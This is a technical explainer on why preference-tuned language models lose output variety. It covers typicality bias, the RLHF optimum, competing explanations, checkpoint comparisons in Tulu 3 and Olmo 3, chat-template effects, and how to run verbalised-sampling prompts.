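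Length could also produce a positive α. Raters often prefer longer answers, and the average log-probability per token can rise with length because the model predicts later tokens from more context. Length is unlikely to fully explain a positive α, since its correlation with helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* is only 0.08. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length alone cannot distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

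Raters can share biases about length and style, and training passes these on to models. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested DPO on judgements from real annotators and found that the trained models learned the annotators' shared biases about length and formatting in every case. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government project that collects votes on model answers, and warns that style influences votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference. If typical answers also tend to have the formatting that raters like, a regression that doesn't control for formatting will overestimate the effect of typicality.

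### Earlier and independent evidence

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had earlier used nearly the same statistic for a different purpose in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They wanted to know whether models give preferred answers higher probabilities than rejected ones. They tested base and SFT models on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets and found low accuracy on all but one dataset. A rate of 55 per cent would be poor for a model that is supposed to rank answers but could still be evidence of a small bias among raters, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

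Chen and colleagues also show that the result can reverse depending on how answer length is handled. They tested four preference-tuned models on one dataset, and the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in 53 to 54 per cent of pairs. When they used the probability of the whole answer, the figure fell to 40 to 42 per cent. Preferred answers are usually longer, and each extra token lowers the whole answer's probability. Because these models had already had preference training, the figures do not directly test the claim about base models, but the same reversal could occur in them.

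The choice of scale matters because a language model generates answers according to their total probability, which is also the quantity in Zhang and colleagues' reward formula. Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone would sample from length-normalised probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use the per-token average for their HelpSteer evidence, and they describe the result of the four-dataset check only as a higher "likelihood", without giving the scale. A convincing replication would report results for both total probability and the per-token average.

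The matched regression still has little independent support. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites the regression's result in its review of earlier work, but the paper's experiments concern supervised fine-tuning and do not test that result.

Studies of reward models provide indirect evidence. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked about the "best" and "worst" thing, and compared the scores with each word's frequency in English. The table shows how many models scored common words significantly higher.

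| Question | Frequency alone | After controlling for positive or negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Much of the effect for "best" therefore seems to arise because positive words are common. The effect for "worst" remains after the adjustment. One-word answers are very different from essays or stories, and a word's overall frequency differs from its probability as an answer to a particular question.

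Christian and colleagues suspect that the remaining preference for common words comes from the pre-trained language model underneath each reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues for this kind of inheritance more generally. In its comparisons on the same "greatest thing" question, Llama 3.2 leaned towards "Freedom" and three sizes of Gemma 2 leaned towards "Love". If typicality bias has a similar origin, a reward model could favour common text even if the raters were unbiased.

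Raters also seem to value some originality. Volunteers for Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations, scored answers for quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues calculated that quality correlated with creativity at 0.34 and with humour at −0.10. Reward models can also score uncommon words highly. One that Christian and colleagues tested ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, among its ten best answers to the "greatest thing" question.

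These results are compatible with a positive α, because the hypothesis concerns answers of equal merit. A rater can reward creativity and still choose the more familiar of two equally good jokes. In a more direct experiment, writers would produce two versions of the same joke or story, equal in length and clarity, one with stock phrases and the other with fresher wording. Raters who did not know the purpose would choose between them. If they consistently chose the stock version, coherence and length would be much less likely to explain the preference.

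## Calculating how a biased reward narrows the output

A positive α would mean that raters tend to prefer familiar text. Whether that preference could make a model tell the same joke five times depends on how training turns small differences in reward into differences in probability. Zhang and colleagues derive this relationship from the RLHF objective. Their result describes the ideal end point of training, and it gives a usable number only if α and β are on matching scales.

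### From the objective to the exponent

The RLHF objective, written J(π) for short, is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The distribution that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best distribution, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

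r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

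The next step is to insert the reward from the typicality hypothesis, r = r_true + α · log π_ref + ε. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β) · exp(ε/β)

The noise factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so Z(x) absorbs it. Multiplying by the π_ref already in the solution then gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

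The sign ∝ means "proportional to". In the exponent, the 1 comes from the KL penalty, which ties the model to its reference, and α/β comes from the raters. For two answers A and B to one prompt, the formula becomes

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = γ · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r_true(A) − r_true(B)]/β

If A and B have equal merit, the last term is zero and training multiplies their log-odds by γ. A positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the answer that was already more probable gains probability relative to the other. If α is zero, γ is 1 and the two answers keep the same proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* for any group of answers with equal rewards. Training can still move probability from worse answers to the group without changing the proportions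 within it.

Raising probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them works like a temperature of 1/γ, a comparison Zhang and colleagues make. However, the power applies to whole answers, whereas the temperature setting applies to one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "Why" 60 per cent of the time and then picks evenly between two jokes, and otherwise starts with "A" and always tells the same third joke. The three jokes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A γ of 3 raises the third joke's probability to 0.54, but a token temperature of 1/3 lowers it to 0.23 because it makes "Why" more likely. For the same reason, raising the temperature setting to γ will not exactly reverse the effect of training.

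### Four equally good jokes

Suppose a base model generates four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25, so that γ is 3. The cubes of the four probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. They add up to 0.1, and dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table. The last two columns show the effective number of jokes and the chance that five separate calls all return the same joke.

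| Bias and penalty | γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Effective number | Same joke five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, any β | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 1% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 11% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.05 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 | 1.2 | 81% |

The last two rows have the same rater bias and differ only in the KL coefficient, which accounts for the change from moderate narrowing to near-total repetition. A small bias with a weak penalty can therefore narrow the output as much as a large bias with a strong penalty.

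Every joke keeps a probability above zero, but in the last row joke D turns up only about once in 4.4 million calls. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that no such answer's probability falls to zero, so some answers can still become too rare for users to see.

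Real jokes are not equally good, and at a small β a slight difference in merit matters a great deal. For joke B to draw level with joke A, its lead in merit must be

r_true(B) − r_true(A) = (α + β) · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, joke B needs a lead in merit of 0.16 to appear as often as the more typical joke. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a joke with that lead would win 54 per cent of comparisons if raters judged on merit alone. With a lead of 0.3, enough to win 57 per cent, joke B would make up about 94 per cent of the output, so the model would still produce mostly one joke, though a less typical one. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a tie-breaker and say their argument requires only that the jokes be approximately equal in merit. How close they must be depends on β, and the margin is narrow at the values used in practice.

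### Why the published α does not give γ

The HelpSteer regression's estimate, 0.57, is on a per-token scale. The derivation uses a whole-answer scale, on which the estimate becomes 0.57/L for an answer of L tokens. Using 0.57 without this conversion, with the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, would wrongly give a γ of 12.4 and joke A 97 per cent of the output.

| How α enters the formula | α used | γ at β = 0.05 | Equivalent temperature | Joke A |
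|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published value, unconverted | 0.57 | 12.4 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Converted for 20-token answers | 0.0285 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Converted for 100-token answers | 0.0057 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

After conversion, the same regression predicts mild narrowing instead of collapse. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent also varies with answer length, so no single γ describes the result.

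An exponent close to 1 can still have a visible effect on long texts. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, the converted bias multiplies the odds between them by about 300. But the reference model is already e⁵⁰ times as likely to produce the more probable answer, so the bias adds relatively little to the existing gap.

The units of reward are another obstacle. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing the reward by β and leaving the KL penalty unweighted gives the same optimization problem. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. The 0.57 comes from helpfulness scores in one dataset, while the 0.05 belongs to a reward model trained on another, so even the converted figures are only illustrations. Making a real prediction would require measuring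 α on the reward model used to train the language model.

The derivation also uses π_ref for two different things: the base model that defines typical text, and the reference for the KL penalty, which is normally the SFT model. Keeping the two apart gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · π_base(y | x)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Under this formula, if the reward is unbiased and the responses have equal merit, training preserves the SFT model's proportions. It does not restore any of the base model's variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed.

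Finally, training may stop well short of π*. The formula is accurate in small simulations. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a simple model two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch between them at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Large language models are harder to predict because they take a limited number of steps from their starting point and learn from a sample of their own answers. When Kirk and colleagues raised β in real training, variety fell, although the formula implies that γ should move closer to 1. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

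### Causes that need no biased rater

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as an additional cause of mode collapse. Each of the causes proposed earlier can narrow the output even when α is zero.

A small β exaggerates any difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival with the same reference probability. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the same lead corresponds to raters preferring the answer only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the model would almost never give the rival answer even though raters were nearly indifferent between the two.

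GX-Chen and colleagues also analyze training on checkable answers, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If one correct method was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum. They count this as a single-peaked target because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. However, the correct answers are no less varied than they were in the starting model. They therefore use "collapse" in their title for both a loss of variety and a failure to create it.

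Their remedy adds −β · log π_ref to the reward of each answer above a chosen quality threshold, which is equivalent to setting α to −β in the derivation above. The exponent γ then becomes zero, and these answers all become equally likely.

Some training omits the KL penalty, as the last stage of Olmo 3 does. β is then zero, and the formula no longer applies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes receive more reward.

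Xiao and colleagues instead want a model to give each answer as often as raters prefer it. Without a KL penalty, a 51 to 49 split among raters would lead the model to give the majority answer every time. With the penalty, the reference model's proportions also affect the result.

Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time and tea 10 per cent, while raters prefer tea by 60 to 40. At a β of 1, the trained model still suggests coffee 86 per cent of the time. At a β of 0.05, it suggests tea 99.7 per cent of the time. The trained model would match any split among the raters only if β were 1 and the reference model suggested both drinks equally often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority view practically disappears. This can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

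To check whether reference models are uneven enough for this to matter, they generated pairs of answers with Llama 2 7B and a smaller model. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, which they suspect is due to differences in length. The finding is limited evidence about variety, because two long texts can differ enormously in total probability even in a model that rarely repeats itself. Many individually improbable texts can together make up most of such a model's output.

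They also tested a replacement for the KL penalty, based on a bonus for randomness, that was meant to bring the model's preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's. At a β of 0.1, the mismatch fell from 1.53 to between 1.33 and 1.40, but the output's entropy was 0.82 to 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of ordinary RLHF. A model can thus represent raters' preferences more accurately without producing more varied output.

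Raters may also disagree because they belong to groups with different tastes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many judgements each group supplied. For example, if 80 per cent of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 20 per cent choose B nine times out of ten, the reward model learns that A wins 74 per cent of the time. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, training with a β of 0.25 would raise A's share of the output to 98.5 per cent.

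Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a minimum distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those that would suit group u:

distance ≥ ε · (1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the reward model's numerical features. Small and distinctive groups fare worst. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity, although a review can easily be both positive and brief. The researchers propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the model for the group it serves worst.

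DPO has a problem of its own, which comes from how it treats rejected answers. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · {log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]})

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss improves, because the rejected answer fell by a larger factor, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely. The pair has given up 0.19 of the total probability, and this comparison does not determine which other answers receive it.

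The imbalance can also grow during training. The slope of log π is 1/π, so as the rejected answer becomes rarer, the loss becomes more sensitive to its probability than to that of the preferred answer. Karouzos and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues on this suppression of rejected answers, and Razin and colleagues on probability moving to outputs that nobody intended to favour. Both effects arise in training on a limited set of pairs and don't follow from the ideal optimum, which DPO shares with RLHF.

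### Predictions that separate the explanations

All five explanations predict narrower output or the neglect of some good answers, so repetition in an aligned model is not evidence for one over the others. They make different predictions about which answers become more likely and what would stop the effect.

| Explanation | Answers that gain | Change that should stop the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | Among equally good answers, those the base model already favoured | Preference data in which typical answers have no advantage at equal merit |
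| Exaggerated reward differences (GX-Chen and colleagues) | The highest-scoring answer, whether typical or not | A larger β, or equalised final probabilities for all good answers |
| Preference collapse (Xiao and colleagues) | At a high β, those the reference model favours, even against raters' wishes; at a low β, the majority's choice | A penalty that does not depend on a reference model |
| One reward for divided opinion (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Those the largest group of raters prefers | A separate reward for each group |
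| DPO's treatment of rejected answers | Possibly answers that appear in no training pair | A loss that also stops preferred answers from losing probability |

The derivation suggests a direct test for typicality bias. A researcher would take many pairs of equally good answers and plot each pair's log-odds after training against its log-odds before. If training had reached the optimum, the points would lie along a line with slope γ. Exaggerated reward differences alone would scatter the points but leave the slope at 1, as long as the remaining errors in reward were unrelated to typicality. Doubling β should also halve the amount by which the slope exceeds 1. Merit is hard to judge, however, and if typical answers are really a little more coherent and the researcher's scores miss this, the slope will exceed 1 even with unbiased raters.

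An experiment that changed only the data would avoid some of this difficulty. It would train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs selected so that the more typical answer wins half the time when the two answers have equal merit. Both models would use the same algorithm, β and number of pairs. Greater variety in the second model would be evidence that the bias causes collapse. Collecting more ordinary pairs would not help, because Skobelev and colleagues observe that distortions from the objective or the raters persist as preference data grows. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work, so their claim that the bias causes collapse rests mainly on the regression and the algebra.

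## Finding the training stage that removes variety

If preference data is the main cause of mode collapse, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. Researchers can check this because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each training stage.

### Comparing checkpoints

The method is to take the base model and every later checkpoint from one line of training, ask them all the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and score the answers. If D is the diversity score, then

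share of the loss at a stage = (D before the stage − D after it) / (D of the base model − D of the final model)

Because the stages always come in the same order, a small loss of variety at DPO may mean that DPO does little to reduce variety, or that SFT had already removed most of it. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the comparison works best with prompts they can continue, such as the opening of a poem.

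O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how each step of a typical training pipeline changes variety. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's group traced the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step, while Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety in story writing fell most at DPO.

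Work on reasoning pointed to SFT instead. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that SFT raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but quickly lowered the share it solved in several attempts, and that later reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline. These studies used different models, training data and tasks, and any of these differences could explain why their results point to different stages.

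### Poems from Tulu 3

Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tulu 3, a family of open models, at the 70-billion-parameter size. Its developers started from the base model Llama 3.1 70B and applied SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The task was to continue poems. Verbalised sampling kept semantic diversity at around 30 per cent throughout, but direct prompting gave these scores:

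| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Points lost at this stage | Share of the previous score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – | – |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 24.6 | 46% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | 10.0 | 52% |

Of the 34.6 points lost by the end of DPO, 24.6 (about 71 per cent) were lost before preference training began. This result, from Zhang and colleagues' own paper, does not support their strong claim that mode collapse is "an inherent property of preference data itself". On these poems, biased preference data could directly explain at most the 10 points lost at DPO, and even some of those may come from exaggerated reward differences or from DPO's treatment of rejected answers.

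The paper acknowledges that variety drops after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and says models need this stage to follow instructions. Even so, removing typicality bias from the preference data would probably not have prevented most of the loss.

The last column of the table gives the hypothesis more support. Each stage removed roughly half of the variety present when it began, so DPO's proportional effect was about as strong as SFT's. This matters when choosing between the two checkpoints, because the SFT model's poems are nearly twice as varied as the DPO model's. Preference training is therefore a substantial cause of the final repetition, although not the largest one here.

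Typicality bias could also enter during SFT. Developers often use other models' answers as demonstrations, and those models may have had preference training. A model fine-tuned on such answers could inherit the raters' bias toward familiar text before it is trained on any preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not test this. An experiment could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers written by people and another on an aligned model's answers to the same prompts, then compare the variety of their outputs.

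The Tulu 3 result covers one model family and one kind of writing. The scores for each stage also do not distinguish good poems from bad ones, so some of the 24.6 points may reflect the loss of incoherent text.

Other evidence also suggests that variety falls early. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) asked models open-ended questions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and found that their outputs were already strikingly similar after SFT. It suggests that the similarity may begin before SFT, but confirming this requires a comparison with the base model. Khoriaty and colleagues included the base model in their test of Olmo 2 7B. Their score fell at every stage, and all three preregistered comparisons were statistically significant.

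### The Olmo 3 study

In a much broader comparison, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics and story writing. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

All the checkpoints come from one base model. For the Think line, the developers used SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, they used about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers. The remaining six models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

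The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Task | Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Think | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
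| | Instruct | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Think | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% |
| | Instruct | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

On average, nearly all of the Think line's drop in variety happened at SFT, while the Instruct line also lost a good deal at DPO. Both ended with just over a third of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent.

The stage that removes the most variety depends on the task as much as on the model line. On stories, SFT caused 90 per cent of the loss up to the end of DPO in the Think line and 84 per cent in the Instruct line, similar to the 71 per cent for Tulu 3's poems. But on news summaries, DPO removed more than twice as much variety from the Instruct line as SFT did. The large drop that Kirk and colleagues found after RLHF was also on summaries, so their result is compatible with an early loss in creative writing.

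Sampling settings explain little of this loss. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended settings and found that the shared settings had lowered its semantic diversity by about 11 per cent, compared with the 62 per cent that the Think line lost at SFT.

The RL-Zero models probably kept the base model's variety in stories because their writing had hardly changed, which makes their figure less encouraging. Their training had no reward for good stories. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but it preferred those from the final Think and Instruct models 97 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 per cent of problems correctly in one attempt, against 93 per cent for Think.

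Reinforcement learning can also narrow a base model's output. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applied it to the base model Qwen 2.5 7B and an instruction-tuned Llama model, using reasoning problems. Variety fell on average across all the questions, including those the models had not yet solved. By the end of training, the models had solved fewer questions in total than the starting models did when sampled repeatedly.

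### Training data as an explanation

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their data. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and the Think model's examples came from two similar teachers that supplied only a narrow range of answers. After SFT, the preferred and rejected answers in each DPO pair were both close to what the Think model already produced, so DPO had little variety left to remove. The Instruct model still had some variety when it reached DPO, so DPO could remove more.

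Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) offer independent support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They fine-tuned models on text written by other models and found that using several sources helped preserve the range of the output. Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can also leave answers too spread out rather than too narrow.

The comparison between the two Olmo 3 lines has a serious confound, however. Instruct SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, so variety first fell by 62 per cent and then partly recovered, to a loss of 38 per cent. This means that further SFT can restore some variety. But the second round of training also removed the reasoning text, added examples of using software tools and gave the model millions more examples. Any of these changes could have contributed, and on two of the 15 tasks variety fell further.

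The DPO data also differed between the lines. A GPT model had judged some of the Instruct pairs, and if its judgments favored typical text, that bias could explain part of the larger drop. A cleaner test would train several copies of the base model on SFT sets of equal size and format that differ only in their number of sources, then train every copy on the same DPO pairs.

Even if the data explanation is correct, it mainly explains when variety disappears. The two lines finished at 38 and 34 per cent, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data may slow the decline without raising the final level.

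### Suppressing the reasoning

Another possible cause was reasoning before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer directly. On most tasks, variety barely changed. Story diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not in the format of the reply.

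The paper states that removing the reasoning never restored variety, but its detailed results include an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality also fell. In comparisons judged by a model, the summaries beat the reference versions 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38.2 per cent. Some of the added variety may therefore have come from worse summaries.

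Karouzos and colleagues also say that changing how a trained model is used cannot by itself fix the loss of variety. Their experiment does not establish this, because it tested only one change to the way the model answers. A different prompt might still produce more varied answers from the same weights.

### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers made up 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. The share was lower in programming, at 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short problems, and below 10 per cent on HumanEval.

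These shares are approximate. For the Think line, the averages in the paper's appendix imply about 95 per cent for IFEval and 65 per cent for MBPP, although the order of the two tasks stays the same. The base model also solved few HumanEval problems, so the estimate of its variety among correct programs there is based on little data.

Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers become less varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised accuracy by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 points for Think. Part of the difference is that Think had few errors left to correct. Stories have no correct answers to check against, so this method cannot show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

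### The effect of chat templates

After SFT, software normally wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where a turn begins and who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template, on nine tasks that included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books.

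Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's semantic diversity from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, the researchers asked for 1,024 random news headlines. With the template, most were about science, while the plain request also produced many about sport, health and politics.

The effect does not depend on preference training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, one of the five models, had been through SFT only, yet its diversity on the same short stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when the researchers removed the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones helped little. Plain labels for the user and the assistant did somewhat better, but the bare instruction gave the most variety. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the layout of a conversation with a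 narrow style of answer.

Two copies of Llama 3.2 3B were fine-tuned on Tulu 3's SFT data, one with a template and one with plain instructions, to measure what is lost by removing the template.

| Format in fine-tuning | Format of the request | Story diversity | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (base model) | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
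| Template | Plain | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

When the model fine-tuned with a template was prompted without it, variety increased, but the model's scores on mathematics and instruction-following fell slightly below the base model's. Prompting without the template seems to have bypassed much of what the model learned in fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned without a template kept most of the variety without this drop in scores. This result is promising, but it comes from one small model, and on two other story tasks the gain over the template version was much smaller.

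Templates also complicate the comparison of checkpoints. If a tester gives the base model a plain prompt and the SFT model a template, the measured loss at SFT includes the template's effect. In the Tulu 3 8B example, the template lowered diversity by about 29 per cent. If it had the same proportional effect on the 70B model's poems, removing it would raise the score after SFT from 20.8 to about 29 per cent, still well below the base model's 45.4. The template could therefore explain part of the early loss, but probably not most of it. Testing the SFT checkpoint with and without the template would show how much it contributes in a particular model.

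### Using the result

If variety drops sharply at SFT, the example answers are worth examining. A developer can draw them from more sources, include several good answers to the same prompt, and test whether the template is causing the drop. Correcting the preference data may still help, but it would affect only the variety that remains after SFT.

When most of the loss of variety occurs during DPO or RLHF, the SFT checkpoint may be better for tasks that need many different answers, provided its quality is acceptable. Checking the preference data for typicality bias and trying a different KL coefficient are also worth the effort in this case.

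A drop in variety during reinforcement learning on checkable answers matters most to people who sample a model repeatedly. They can measure the share of problems the model solves in one attempt and the share it solves within 16, before and after this training. If the one-attempt share rises and the 16-attempt share does not fall, the model has become more reliable without losing the ability to find solutions. If the 16-attempt share falls, the training has removed useful approaches.

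If the loss of variety disappears when the tester counts only correct answers, there is little reason to reverse it. The most useful test runs this check on the user's own task, because the same Instruct model lost most of its variety at SFT when writing stories but at DPO when summarizing news.

People who use a model through a company's chat service usually cannot choose a checkpoint or remove the template, but they can change the wording of the request and how many answers it asks for.

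## Writing and running a verbalised-sampling prompt

Verbalised sampling changes the wording of a request and the number of answers it asks for, so anyone who can type a prompt can use it. A full run has four steps:

1. Ask for k answers to the request, each with its text and a probability.
2. Split the reply into texts and numbers, which programmers call parsing.
3. Keep every answer or choose one. A weighted draw gives each answer a chance in proportion to its written probability, while a uniform draw gives them all the same chance.
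4. Repeat in new calls until there are N answers. This takes N/k calls, rounded up.

Zhang and colleagues set k to 5 for creative writing and to 20 for questions with short answers, such as "Name a US state". If N is not a multiple of k, the last call produces more answers than needed. Discarding the extra answers at random is safer than cutting off the end of the last list, because conventional answers may tend to come first.

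### The published prompt and its variants

The paper's ready-made prompt goes in the system message, where developers put standing instructions. It tells the model to answer every request with five possible responses, each in its own tags with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. The user then sends an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.

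Most people using a chat window cannot edit the system message, so the page for Zhang and colleagues' software package offers a version of the prompt to paste above the request. This version specifies ten responses of 50 to 100 words each. It includes instructions to use both tags and JSON, a standard format for labelled data, so the reply may arrive in either form.

The creative-writing experiments used different wording again. Their prompts ask only for JSON and define the probability as an estimate for that response "relative to the full distribution". They tell the model to sample at random only when they also set a probability range. For reproducing the paper's results, this wording and the experiments' temperature of 0.7 are a better starting point than the package's example, which uses 1.0.

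Zhang and colleagues also tested three changes to the basic prompt. In one, VS-CoT (CoT is short for "chain of thought"), the model writes out its reasoning before giving the answers and probabilities. Another, VS-Multi, collects the answers in batches within one conversation. The user states the total number of answers and requests the first batch, then asks for alternatives in each later message, with all earlier answers still in the context.

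The other change is to set a probability ceiling by asking the model only for answers with a probability below, say, 0.10. On poems, stories and jokes, lowering the ceiling as far as 0.001 generally increased variety. On questions with a limited set of answers, GPT-4.1's coverage peaked at a ceiling of about 0.1, and precision tended to fall as the ceiling dropped below 0.9. Ceilings under 0.01 often produced empty replies. This is unsurprising, because if a question has 20 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.05, so none is below 0.01.

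### One call with k = 5

Suppose a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the reply gives the probabilities in the second column.

| Joke | Written probability | Normalised probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.647 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.824 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.941 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.059 | 1.000 |

The written probabilities add up to 0.85. A weighted draw needs weights that add up to 1, so the software normalises them:

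normalised probability = written probability / sum of the written probabilities

It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the first joke whose running total exceeds that number. A value of 0.70 selects joke C. Over many draws from this list, the effective number of jokes would be 4.3, compared with 5 for a uniform draw.

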